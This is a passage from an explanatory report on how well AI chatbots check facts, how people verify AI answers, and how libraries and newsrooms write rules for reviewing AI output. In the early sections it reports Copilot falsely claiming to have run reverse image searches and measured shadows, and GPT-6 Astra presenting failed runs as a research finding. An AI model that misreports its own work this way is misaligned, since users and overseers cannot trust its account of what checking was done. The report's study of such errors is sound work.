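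Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. GPT-5 said this of a Reuters picture from Gaza, explaining that it had not found the picture at Reuters or any other agency. Copilot concluded that a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar had been taken by a John Smith at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It falsely claimed to have extracted data from the file, run three reverse image searches and measured shadows.

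The test used published photographs, which suit reverse image search. Chatbots are more useful for a picture with no earlier copy online, because they can combine clues from signs, plants and buildings. In a separate test by Bellingcat, three ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, Google's image search tool, at identifying where photos were taken. Bellingcat's Foeke Postma uses chatbots to interpret details he might miss, which he can then verify. Newer models have replaced all those in both tests, so the 5 percent success rate applies to chatbots as they were in 2025.

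Free app users may still get an older or weaker model than the one covered in the news. In its trial of chatbots as checkers, Full Fact tested three versions of Gemini because it could not tell which one the public was using. The table shows what each main test covered.

| Test | Systems | Size | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | more than 3,000 answers | journalists at 22 broadcasters |
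| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | seven chatbots, including GPT-5 | 10 photographs, 280 queries | Tow Center researchers |
| McLaren and Rowe, 2025 | several chatbots | 1 invented case | two law librarians |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2,100 questions, 12,600 answers | answer key from BBC reports |
| Jacobson, on Hibrid.info, June 2026 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Alice | not stated | Hibrid.info researchers |
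| Huo, August 2026 | six chatbots, four search engines | 30 questions | NPR and NewsGuard |
| Full Fact, 2026 | several leading chatbots | 22 questions, asked repeatedly | fact-checkers and data scientists |

### A system that writes fact-checks

Some researchers have built software for a single part of the fact-checker's job. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) presents QRAFT, a program that writes the article using a claim, verdict and evidence supplied by a person. The research team included staff from Full Fact and from fact-checking organisations in Spain and Italy.

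The team first interviewed four experienced fact-checkers, who wanted an article to explain where a claim came from and address each likely meaning of it. They doubted that AI could do this. One said language models make up arguments and web addresses to fit the verdict they are given. Another complained that the models summarise the evidence without arguing from it.

QRAFT divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model. A planner extracts the main points from every document and makes an outline, and a writer turns the outline into a draft. The planner can revise the outline and ask for another draft up to five times. An editor then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and lists changes to make, and this review can also run up to five times. The team used GPT-4o for the editor and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the other two.

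QRAFT scored better on automatic measures than the other text-generating systems the team tried. But professional fact-checkers who evaluated its articles found serious limitations, and the team concluded that QRAFT was considerably worse than expert writers and needed constant supervision. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so a new version of QRAFT might come much closer to expert writers. The difference between the automatic scores and the professionals' judgments is a more lasting problem, because most later systems have been evaluated only with automatic scores.

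### One claim through a CheckThat! system

In 2026 CheckThat!, a set of competitions for researchers in automated fact-checking, included the same task. Eleven teams received 1,158 claims, each with a verdict and an average of about eight articles as evidence, and their programs had to write full fact-checks. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these programs in enough detail to show how it handles a claim. Suppose the program receives the claim that a mayor halved the police budget, the verdict "false", and articles showing a cut of 10 percent.

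The program first cuts the articles into overlapping pairs of sentences and ranks the pairs by how close they are in meaning to the claim. A second model scores the top-ranked pairs more carefully. The program then takes one passage from each source before taking a second from any, so one long article cannot crowd out the rest.

Next, a language model makes a plan with three to six supporting points, each tied to an exact quotation. The plan also has a place for doubts. If the articles had shown a cut of 49 percent, the model should record there that the evidence fits the verdict poorly, and the finished article should include that doubt.

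The same model then drafts 250 to 450 words, with a source after every factual sentence. Human fact-checks in the test collection average 2,105 words, so much of the background that the four experts wanted would not fit. The model revises the draft sentence by sentence only if it has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or a substantial factual sentence without a citation.

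In the last stage, the program audits the citations. It deletes any web address that does not belong to one of the supplied articles. If the sentence about the 10 percent cut has no source, the program looks for a passage that implies it and attaches that passage's address. If the sentence has two sources and one adds little, the program removes that one.

These rules seem to let some unsupported citations through. Suppose the draft cites a supplied article for the 10 percent figure, but that article covers only the mayor's election. The audit would leave the citation in place because the address is valid and the sentence has exactly one source. The revision step might have caught the error, but a draft with plenty of citations never reaches that step. Hasan and colleagues name matching evidence to claims as the main remaining difficulty.

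The competition's scoring also has a weakness. It averages four measures: how closely the article's meaning matches a human fact-check, two measures of whether sources support the sentences that cite them, and the share of the supplied sources that the article uses. A very small language model judges the support. The program described in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) came second with 0.484 out of 1, behind a winner at about 0.546. It filled in a template with "According to", the name of a website and a sentence copied from the page, and used no AI to write its prose.

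When Galat and Rizoiu let language models write whole articles instead, the score fell by 0.026 with a small model and 0.070 with a larger one. They also ran the judge's own model on each sentence in advance and looked for a replacement whenever a sentence failed. This changed at least one sentence in 60 percent of the articles, and in those the score for support rose from near zero to near one. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge fitting their program to the scoring rules. A newspaper would be unlikely to publish a string of copied sentences, so second place in this contest does little to show whether a program can write a useful fact-check.

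### When one model checks another

Checking a chatbot's answers with a second model is inexpensive, but as with a second image detector, how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in 100 statements, and a second model catches 80 percent of the errors it has no particular reason to share. If it has no reason to share any of the ten, two remain. But if six came from a web page that both models rely on, the second model will miss all six and about one of the other four, leaving about seven.

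Chatbots often share sources. In Suzgun and Zou's test, English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall and among the top three for all six regions. A second chatbot that searched in English for the share of merchant sailors from India would probably find the same 10 to 12 percent and appear to confirm the first one's error. A fact-checker would count the two matching answers as one source.

Models can also learn the same errors in training, or miss the kinds of errors they make themselves. Yao, Sun and Xue (*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM write 92 news stories, all containing something false. They then asked three models whether each story was accurate. The table shows how many stories each model misjudged, excluding those on which it gave no verdict.

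| Model that checked | Misjudged, of 47 stories by GPT-4o | Misjudged, of 45 stories by GLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 | 2 |
| GLM-4 | 8 | 10 |

A checker from another company cut the errors on GLM's stories from ten to two but made almost no difference on GPT-4o's. The counts do not show whether the three models failed on the same eight stories by GPT-4o, but if they did, a vote among the models would have missed all eight. When Yao and colleagues split the stories into 1,337 single claims, GPT-4o and GLM each wrongly assessed more claims from their own stories. These models date from 2024, and their error rates are out of date.

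Newer models still favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. As *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out, a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer really is better, and on matters of taste this is hard to distinguish from bias. That explanation does not apply to Epoch's tasks, because the human work was better.

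A second model is more useful when it receives the cited document and a narrow question, such as whether the document gives the figure in the sentence. The check then does not depend on the model's own search or memory, but it still does not show whether the document is right.

### Where AI matches or beats people

Software is better than people at comparing large numbers of references with databases, as the *Lancet* audit showed. Because it also makes mistakes, it is best used to choose which references a person should look up.

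For ordinary readers, the best comparison is with searching the web themselves, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a tie. In the NPR test, chatbots challenged propaganda more often than search engines did. Together, these results make a good case that an untrained person loses little, and may gain, by asking a current chatbot about a widely reported political claim instead of searching the web. The case is weaker for local news, languages that search tools cover badly and events from the past hour.

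The evidence on professional work is more mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, dropped basic chart-making from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart on its first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that work. On the remaining tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee. GPT-6 Astra also made an error relevant to anyone who checks evidence when it ran an experiment with limits so tight that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing.

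None of these tests gave professional fact-checkers and the newest models the same amount of time to check the same previously unchecked claims. The claims would have to be unchecked because a chatbot could otherwise find a published fact-check and repeat its verdict.

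## Studies of how people check AI answers

Most people who read a chatbot's answer have never checked claims for a living, but they might make fewer mistakes if teachers taught them professionals' checking habits or software companies built those habits into chatbots. The obvious habit to start with is lateral reading, which researchers studied by watching people judge websites.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

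In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. The participants judged live websites and said aloud what they were thinking. They could click links, open new tabs and search as they normally would.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students preferred the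 College.

In another task, participants looked at minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages lead to higher prices and fewer jobs. The site describes itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions this.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
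| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Average score for minimumwage.com, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers did better because they found out who ran a site before reading it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the group's name and read about its history on Wikipedia. When he came back to the article, he noticed that its advice not to single out any group was an argument against programmes that protect gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

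Most of the historians read the article itself carefully. Seven of the ten commented on its references, and several trusted the site more because it cited real journals. Readers can make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer that lists genuine references. Some historians tried to investigate the sites but lacked the search skills. One typed the name of minimumwage.com as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

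The three groups also differed in age and daily work, so the scores alone cannot prove that lateral reading caused the better judgments. But two historians left the pages as quickly as the fact-checkers did and were not misled by the College's site, which suggests that lateral reading matters more than occupation. The tasks also suited lateral reading, because both sites hid facts about their owners that a search would reveal. Readers can't judge whether a chatbot's sentence is true by learning who owns the chatbot. The closest equivalent is to open the source it cites and search for the claim elsewhere.

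### Lessons in questioning a chatbot

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from before ChatGPT, by McGrew (2020) and by Brodsky and colleagues (2021), as evidence that people who actively check claims judge them more accurately.

In a more recent trial, reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils at a French middle school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in judging answers. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

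The workshop group accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, and the other pupils accepted 66.7 percent. After accepting one, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others, a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The difference in marks was much smaller, at about 0.3 standard deviations (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

Even those results may overstate the workshop's effect. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the remaining ones would have scored higher even if the workshop had no effect. The lesson also did not cover checking facts against outside sources. Asking a chatbot a follow-up question is a little like reading further down the same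 website. It can fill in an incomplete answer, but it is less likely than checking an outside source to expose a false one.

Other attempts at teaching have had mixed results. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short course did not reduce students' reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes a 2023 attempt to teach people where a model tends to fail, which did not make their answers more accurate. The researchers then measured whether people knew when to use a model and when to avoid it, and found that teaching did help. The two measures can give different results because someone who rightly distrusts an answer may still be unable to find the correct one.

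### What people say they do

In May 2025, a survey asked 1,503 American adults about mistakes in AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 890 people gave a usable answer when asked whether, why and how they check. Of these, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always do, and 24 percent said they check rarely or never. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini.

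Many people checked AI answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes or had seen it make one. One had received references that did not exist. Others checked because they were responsible for the work or feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. Among those who did not check, some said they trusted the AI, one because "it has access to the entire internet". Others said that their uses were unimportant or that checking would take up the time they were trying to save.

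In describing how they checked AI answers, only 25 percent mentioned comparing the answer with another source, usually through a search engine or website. Some of the others probably did so without mentioning it. But people also counted rereading an answer for tone, grammar or relevance as checking, and that kind of rereading would not catch a fabricated citation.

Surveys give very different figures for how many people always check AI answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and 14 of them (1.4 percent) always verified answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify.

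The surveys differed in both their samples and their questions. Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as reviewing the chatbot's sources or consulting an expert, and few people would claim to take such a step every time. Because the share varies so much between surveys, at 1, 13 or 38 percent, it is a poor guide to what anyone does with a particular answer. The surveys are more useful for learning why people skip a check.

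### What people did

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. Those who relied on the chatbot less read the task carefully and looked for specific passages.

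The chemistry students at the University of Michigan missed many fabricated references even though checking was part of their assignment. People who use a chatbot at home have less incentive to be careful.

Lau and colleagues compared what people say about themselves with how well they judge AI output. They wrote a 13-item questionnaire about habits such as verifying AI answers and wanting to understand how AI works. They had 191 online volunteers fill it in and judge 12 statements, half of them false, shown in a chatbot window. Six statements came with a link to a page with relevant evidence. The other six had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. Participants answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" for each statement.

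Volunteers who scored one point higher on the questionnaire got about 7 percentage points more of the statements right, but their scores accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in accuracy and 2 percent of the variation in how much checking people reported afterwards. In the French trial, pupils' answers to questionnaires about ChatGPT and their own thinking did not predict their marks, although those questionnaires were less directly about checking.

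The largest difference appeared on the six statements without a useful link, where each additional point on the scale was associated with a score about 10 percentage points higher. Lau and colleagues think high scorers on the scale looked for evidence elsewhere. They may be right, but they relied on participants' memories of what they did rather than records of their searches. The scoring also rewarded guessing, because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. Guessing on all six statements would produce three correct answers on average, compared with none for answering "unsure" each time. High scorers on the scale may have checked more, known more or been more willing to commit to an answer.

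### Confidence labels and source links

A chatbot could display a warning when its answer is doubtful. Warren and colleagues tested how such signals affect people by showing 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a short conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. The false medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of the correct 100. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some other signal or nothing extra.

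People rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who saw a brief statement of confidence, high confidence raised the rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about as much as being correct did.

The experiment found no sign that confidence signals worked differently on right and wrong answers. A "high confidence" label made false answers more believable too, so such labels can help only if high-confidence answers are usually right. The type of signal had little effect on people's trust, and that effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. People then judged confident mistakes more harshly than cautious ones.

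Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who differed on what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there would be no need to check it again.

Participants in the experiment saw only a still picture, so they could not open the sources. Warren and colleagues describe earlier work by Kim and colleagues that comes closer to ordinary use. In that work, adding sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still sometimes relied on it too much.

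Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. If highlighting causes as many errors as it prevents, it does not improve overall accuracy.

### A button that checks the summary

Software can also do some of the checking. For *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, Momeni and Hoeber (2026) built a research tool that summarises a student's saved articles, with a citation after each point. When the student asks for a fact-check, a language model compares the points with their sources and marks each as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. It may also suggest a correction, which the student can accept, change or dismiss.

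Momeni and Hoeber randomly assigned 36 computer science students to use either this tool or a version in which they wrote their own notes. The students researched the security of internet routing in two sessions a week apart. Those with the AI tool started an average of 4.2 fact-checks and accepted 1.2 corrections (29 percent) in the first session, and started 7.8 and accepted 2.8 (36 percent) in the second.

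Those percentages are shares of all the fact-checks students started, including any that found every point supported and so left nothing to correct. They therefore do not show that students rejected about two-thirds of the corrections.

The students also had good reason to be selective. Two networking experts reviewed 60 of the tool's verdicts and found that it was right 91 percent of the time when it called a point supported, but only 68 percent when it called one contradicted. It wrongly flagged 14 percent of supported points and missed 22 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates, in a set of summaries with 100 points, 20 of them unsupported, the tool would catch about 16 of the 20 and also flag about 11 supported ones. About four in ten of its warnings would be false alarms, so a student who accepted every correction would damage some accurate sentences.

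After the second session, the students wrote down what they had learned, with their saved material still on the screen. Those with the AI tool described an average of 10.6 accurate concepts, compared with 8.1 for those without it, but made fewer connections between them (2.7 compared with 4.5). They also reported smaller gains in certainty, which may have been appropriate, since they had spent part of the time correcting the AI's errors.

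The tool did not clearly add to students' total work. Those who used it spent slightly less time searching in the second session, though this difference could be due to chance, and they resumed their earlier research 40 seconds faster. But the experiment tested summaries, editing and fact-checking together, and no group checked the same summaries by hand, so the results can't show whether the fact-checking button made students more accurate.

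### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lau and colleagues define it more narrowly, as favouring AI even when another source contradicts it. A library patron who believes a chatbot over the librarian would fit their definition.

Ignorance of AI's mistakes is only a small part of the explanation. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but knowing this does not help someone spot which answer is wrong. About one in nine of those who described their checking said they check when something looks suspicious, contradicts what they know or seems absurd. But the wrong answers in the screenshot experiment looked almost as accurate as the right ones, so people who wait to feel suspicious will miss many errors.

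People also check AI answers less when the tool has a good record. One respondent checked results at first but came to trust the AI more after using it for a long time. This is partly sensible. If one answer in five is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a user finds an error every ten minutes on average. If one in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes 100 minutes. Few people would check for that long to avoid a bad film recommendation, though they should to avoid a wrong drug dose.

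People who check less can still end up with fewer errors if the chatbot is more accurate. Suppose a chatbot makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers and its users catch half, leaving 100. If a better model makes 20 errors and its users catch none, only 20 remain. The danger is that people carry the habit of not checking into subjects where the chatbot is worse, such as the specialist chemistry for which the Michigan students needed journal references.

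Noticing a problem is not enough either, since some people hesitated over false statements and then accepted them. Clerc and colleagues suggest that their workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on their doubts, but not much better at spotting poor prompts. A fixed routine, such as opening every source before quoting it, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on feeling suspicious first.

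### Would trained checkers do better?

Most of the people in these studies had little reason to be careful. Lau and colleagues paid their participants £1.70 for about 17 minutes and did not penalise them for wrong judgments. The French pupils received no grade. Fact-checkers, by contrast, may have to publish a correction if they miss an error, and at least one colleague usually reads their draft before publication. Trained checkers also know where to look. A networking specialist could recognise many of the false alarms that a student new to the subject would accept.

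These results probably overstate how often a professional would accept a false answer. But expertise in one kind of checking does not automatically carry over to another. The historians evaluated sources for a living, and most of them still failed to discover what the College of Pediatricians was. A fact-checker who excels at investigating websites might be less alert to a mistranslated quotation or a missing page in an AI summary.

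The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study also worked under good conditions, with a few minutes for each site, no other work to finish and researchers watching them. A checker near the end of a shift, with 60 alerts from a tool that is usually right, may behave more like the volunteers. None of these studies gave professional fact-checkers or librarians a set of chatbot answers with known errors and counted how many they caught.

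## Written rules for using and reviewing AI

Professional organisations have had to write rules for reviewing AI output without knowing how many errors a trained reviewer catches. Their rules are good evidence of what librarians and journalists have decided to allow, but much weaker evidence of what they do at work. 404 Media reported that the technology site Ars Technica already had a written AI policy when it published an article with fake quotations generated by an AI tool, and that it later retracted the article. Fengler describes a study that compared the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations with what fact-checkers told interviewers. The study found no basic conflict between the two, though the interviewees may have described the rules rather than their own habits.

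### The American Library Association's guidance

The American Library Association's council approved its guidance on AI on 28 June 2026 by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). Council members thought the document needed more on school libraries and copyright. They approved it anyway, partly because many libraries were waiting for it before writing their own policies, according to Tepe's *ALA Councilor Report* (2026). A committee will review the gaps and report at the council's winter meeting.

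The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) advises each library to define for itself what "meaningful human review" means in its work with AI. The definition should specify who reviews the output, what training and subject knowledge they need, when they review it, and what authority they have to question, correct, reject or escalate it.

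A library that uses AI to draft a Spanish page about borrowing laptops could assign the review to a Spanish speaker at the loans desk who has learned what mistakes the tool tends to make. This person would read the page before it goes online and could refuse to publish it. A fluent speaker who didn't know the loan rules might not notice that the page lists the wrong fine. Someone who knew the rules but saw the page a week after it went online would be too late to help the first borrowers, and someone without authority could object to the page but not stop its publication.

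The association also warns that automation moves most of the decisions to the end of a task, which it considers especially harmful in cataloguing. A cataloguer who starts with five suggested subject headings, instead of first working out what the book is about, may judge those five carefully but not think of others. The association still allows AI to suggest headings, as long as staff with relevant expertise make the final decision. A library could reduce the risk by having cataloguers write down their own headings before they see the suggestions, but this would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

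The association says libraries should train staff to document errors, but it does not specify what to write down. To calculate an error rate, a library would also have to record how many outputs its staff reviewed.

The association lets libraries check a sample of catalogue records where appropriate, with procedures that depend on the scale and risk of the work. It gives no sample sizes. If AI adds headings to 10,000 records and staff find no mistakes in a random sample of 100, the library still can't rule out 300 bad records, because a sample that size would miss a 3 percent error rate about one time in 20. That might be acceptable for genre labels on novels, but less so for local history or sensitive subjects. Sampling also leaves any errors in the unchecked records uncorrected. For AI content in public services and communications, the association wants human oversight before use.

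Libraries should keep search methods that don't depend on AI, including known-item search and browsing by subject. The association wants these methods to be predictable and explainable. They also help with fabricated citations, because a librarian learns more from an exact title search that finds nothing than from an AI search that returns five similar books. The association tells librarians to help patrons verify AI claims during the reference interview, but it doesn't set out steps for tracing a suspect citation. Reference desks must therefore still rely on procedures librarians have worked out themselves.

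Those procedures may need to change to protect privacy. The association recommends that libraries forbid staff to enter reference interactions into an AI system unless the library has formally approved the system for that use. A librarian who pastes a patron's whole email into a public chatbot to identify a half-remembered article would break such a rule.

A library may also decide to delay, reject or stop using an AI product. The association calls a considered decision to do so "an affirmative professional choice" and counts a lack of staff to review the output as a valid reason. A library that adopts a product should be able to document a clear benefit and adequate safeguards. Most of the burden of proof therefore falls on libraries that adopt AI, although refusing a useful tool can also harm patrons, for example by leaving a blind reader without image descriptions. Global Voices, an international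 news site, similarly limits its use of language models and expects people to do its writing and translation.

### Training for library workers

The American Library Association recommends that staff get paid time to learn how AI works and where it fails, and it plans online training on its AI guidance (*ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, 2026).

Carson and Parrott wrote *Challenges*, a 2026 lesson, for the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a consortium of academic libraries in the northwestern United States. The lesson introduces library workers to automation bias, fabricated sources, academic integrity and the confusing mix of rules across institutions. One example is Aisha, a library chatbot that promoted links and services that did not exist. Each topic ends with a question for reflection, such as what the worker's own library is doing to regulate or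 enable AI.

The Aisha case is useful because library workers can check an answer about their own services without special expertise. The lesson is less convincing when it reports that Grok and Claude indicated they were willing to admit what they don't know. Trainees would learn more by asking each chatbot about an invented book and recording the answer.

A general lesson can make reviewers suspicious of AI output, but it can't give them the subject knowledge that the association also expects. A cataloguer who understands automation bias still can't check a Tamil summary without reading Tamil. Short courses for students and other users have also had mixed results in studies, so attending one is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch more errors.

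### Fact-checkers' and journalists' policies

Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* promises that people write all the charity's fact-checks and that at least two senior colleagues review each one. Other content made with AI's help requires only one human reviewer. A video script drafted with AI could therefore get less review than an article written entirely by a person. Staff must fully verify any research done with AI before using it.

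Faktograf's *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025) covers more tasks. Staff at the Croatian fact-checking organisation may use AI for transcription, translation, summaries, headlines and research, but not to make the final assessment of whether a claim is true. The person who used the tool reviews the output, and an editor then verifies any output meant for journalism. Faktograf also promises to publish a list of the AI tools it uses and what it uses them for.

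NewsGuard, which rates news sites, forbids using AI to draft its journalism but lets AI suggest copy edits. It also uses AI to translate finished English work, and a native speaker then checks the translation line by line. The German news agency dpa (2026) allows AI to summarize reports that a journalist has written and verified, or to turn them into audio scripts. A journalist must then check the result.

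| Organisation | Main permitted tasks | Reviewer | Moment of review | Record kept | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Library Association | draft descriptions, subject headings, summaries, translation support | someone the library names, with relevant expertise | before public use; sampling possible for catalogue records | errors, in a form the library chooses | when and how the library uses AI, above a threshold it sets |
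| Full Fact | research, images, help with content | one person; two senior colleagues for fact-checks | before use of research and before publication | none specified | all AI images; a general promise for other external content |
| Faktograf | transcription, translation, summaries, research | the user, then an editor | before sharing or publication | tools and purposes | public list of tools; labels on AI audio and video |
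| NewsGuard | copy edits, translation, searches, flagging possible false claims | several editors; a native speaker for translations | before publication | none specified | public description of its AI use |
| dpa | summaries, scripts and other versions of verified reports | a journalist | before publication | "documentation", with no details | public list of example tools |

All five organisations keep people responsible for the result. The three fact-checking and rating organisations and dpa also agree that AI should not be the final check on accuracy. NewsGuard applies this to programs that detect AI-written text, and VERA Files' protocol applies it to image detectors. Only the American Library Association explicitly recommends recording errors. The others may keep such records privately, but their published rules don't require them.

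Policies differ on AI-generated images. Dpa generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in news, while Full Fact and Faktograf allow AI images if they are labelled. A template policy from Poynter (2025) would let a newsroom use AI to alter how real people or events appear if it labelled the change clearly and had an editorial justification. Faktograf forbids any AI edit that changes the informational content or context of an authentic photograph. Faktograf's rule is safer for fact-checkers because readers may share an altered picture without its label.

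Chatbots for the public are also hard to review, because nobody can read each answer before the user does. Faktograf promises human oversight of everything it publishes, but it allows chatbots that summarise its articles if it helped choose their training data. For those chatbots, oversight seems to mean controlling the sources. NewsGuard requires several people to review all its AI-assisted work, yet it also offers a chatbot that answers news questions from sources it has vetted.

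Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, tests its chatbot every two weeks and has negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. The chatbot can still give a wrong answer between tests to a migrant who needs advice right away, but the tests can show which questions it shouldn't answer.

European law treats disclosure and review partly as alternatives. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or it has been under editorial control, provided that someone also holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception gives newsrooms a reason to claim they have reviewed a text even when an editor has barely looked at it. The European Commission (2026)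 addressed the exception in its July guidelines, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the exception requires substantive review rather than a cursory check. The American Library Association, by contrast, recommends both review and disclosure.

### A source nobody on shift can read

Suppose a post claims that a foreign ministry has ordered everyone to leave a border town. The only primary source is a four-page statement in Amharic, which nobody on shift can read, so a fact-checker asks an AI tool to translate and summarize it. The summary reads "the ministry ordered residents to leave", but the original means "advised".

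Under Faktograf's code, the fact-checker may use the tool but must review the summary before an editor verifies it. The code doesn't explicitly require either of them to read Amharic. Both could find that the summary matches the machine translation and approve a false verdict because of the AI's mistake, even though the AI didn't make the final assessment.

The American Library Association's advice would stop a library from publishing the summary until a qualified person had checked it, because the association rejects AI as a substitute for qualified translation when accuracy or safety is at stake. Full Fact's promise to verify AI research fully should have the same effect, although Full Fact doesn't explain how to verify a text that nobody can read. Dpa could use the summary as a lead, but not as the final verification.

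NewsGuard has the clearest translation rule of the five, but it covers translations of NewsGuard's own English articles. For research, analysts must verify and cite the direct source. NewsGuard does not specify who should verify it when the analyst can't read the language.

CNTI's research review *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* supports caution with these tools, especially for languages with relatively little text for AI to learn from. A second translation tool could make the same mistake as the first.

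None of these policies covers what the fact-checker should do while waiting for a speaker of the language. The fact-checker can still use the summary to find the decisive sentence, then send the original Amharic to a colleague at another organisation, who can check it in a minute or two. If readers need something immediately, the newsroom can link to the statement and say it hasn't confirmed what the ministry ordered. An Amharic speaker should read all four pages before the newsroom publishes a verdict, because the summary may have left out an exception.

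The newsroom should also avoid quoting the summary as the ministry's words. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that *The New York Times* printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, even though there was no language barrier, and had to publish a correction. Someone should save the Amharic text, the machine translation and the name of the person who checked it, so that an editor can trace any mistake the next morning.

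### When the reviewer has no time

Journalists call a required human check on AI output a "human in the loop", but the check can become a formality. An editor with an hour to approve 40 AI-assisted items has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to read a short summary but not to open five sources. The editor's approval would still satisfy a policy that required only human review.

The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries, and several were worried about overloaded editors. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, said people can easily move on to an almost finished article without opening the cited passages. Lack of time may not be the only reason they do this. In three studies with 1,372 participants, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found that people adopted deliberately wrong AI answers and still became more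 confident.

The Indian news site Scroll addresses the reviewing workload most directly, by limiting how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. African Women in Media's newsroom toolkit (2026) requires human review with a checklist before publication and includes the work of correcting AI in workload assessments. The group adds that women journalists do a disproportionate share of this work. Counting it gives an editor evidence that the assigned work doesn't fit into a shift, though it doesn't create more time.

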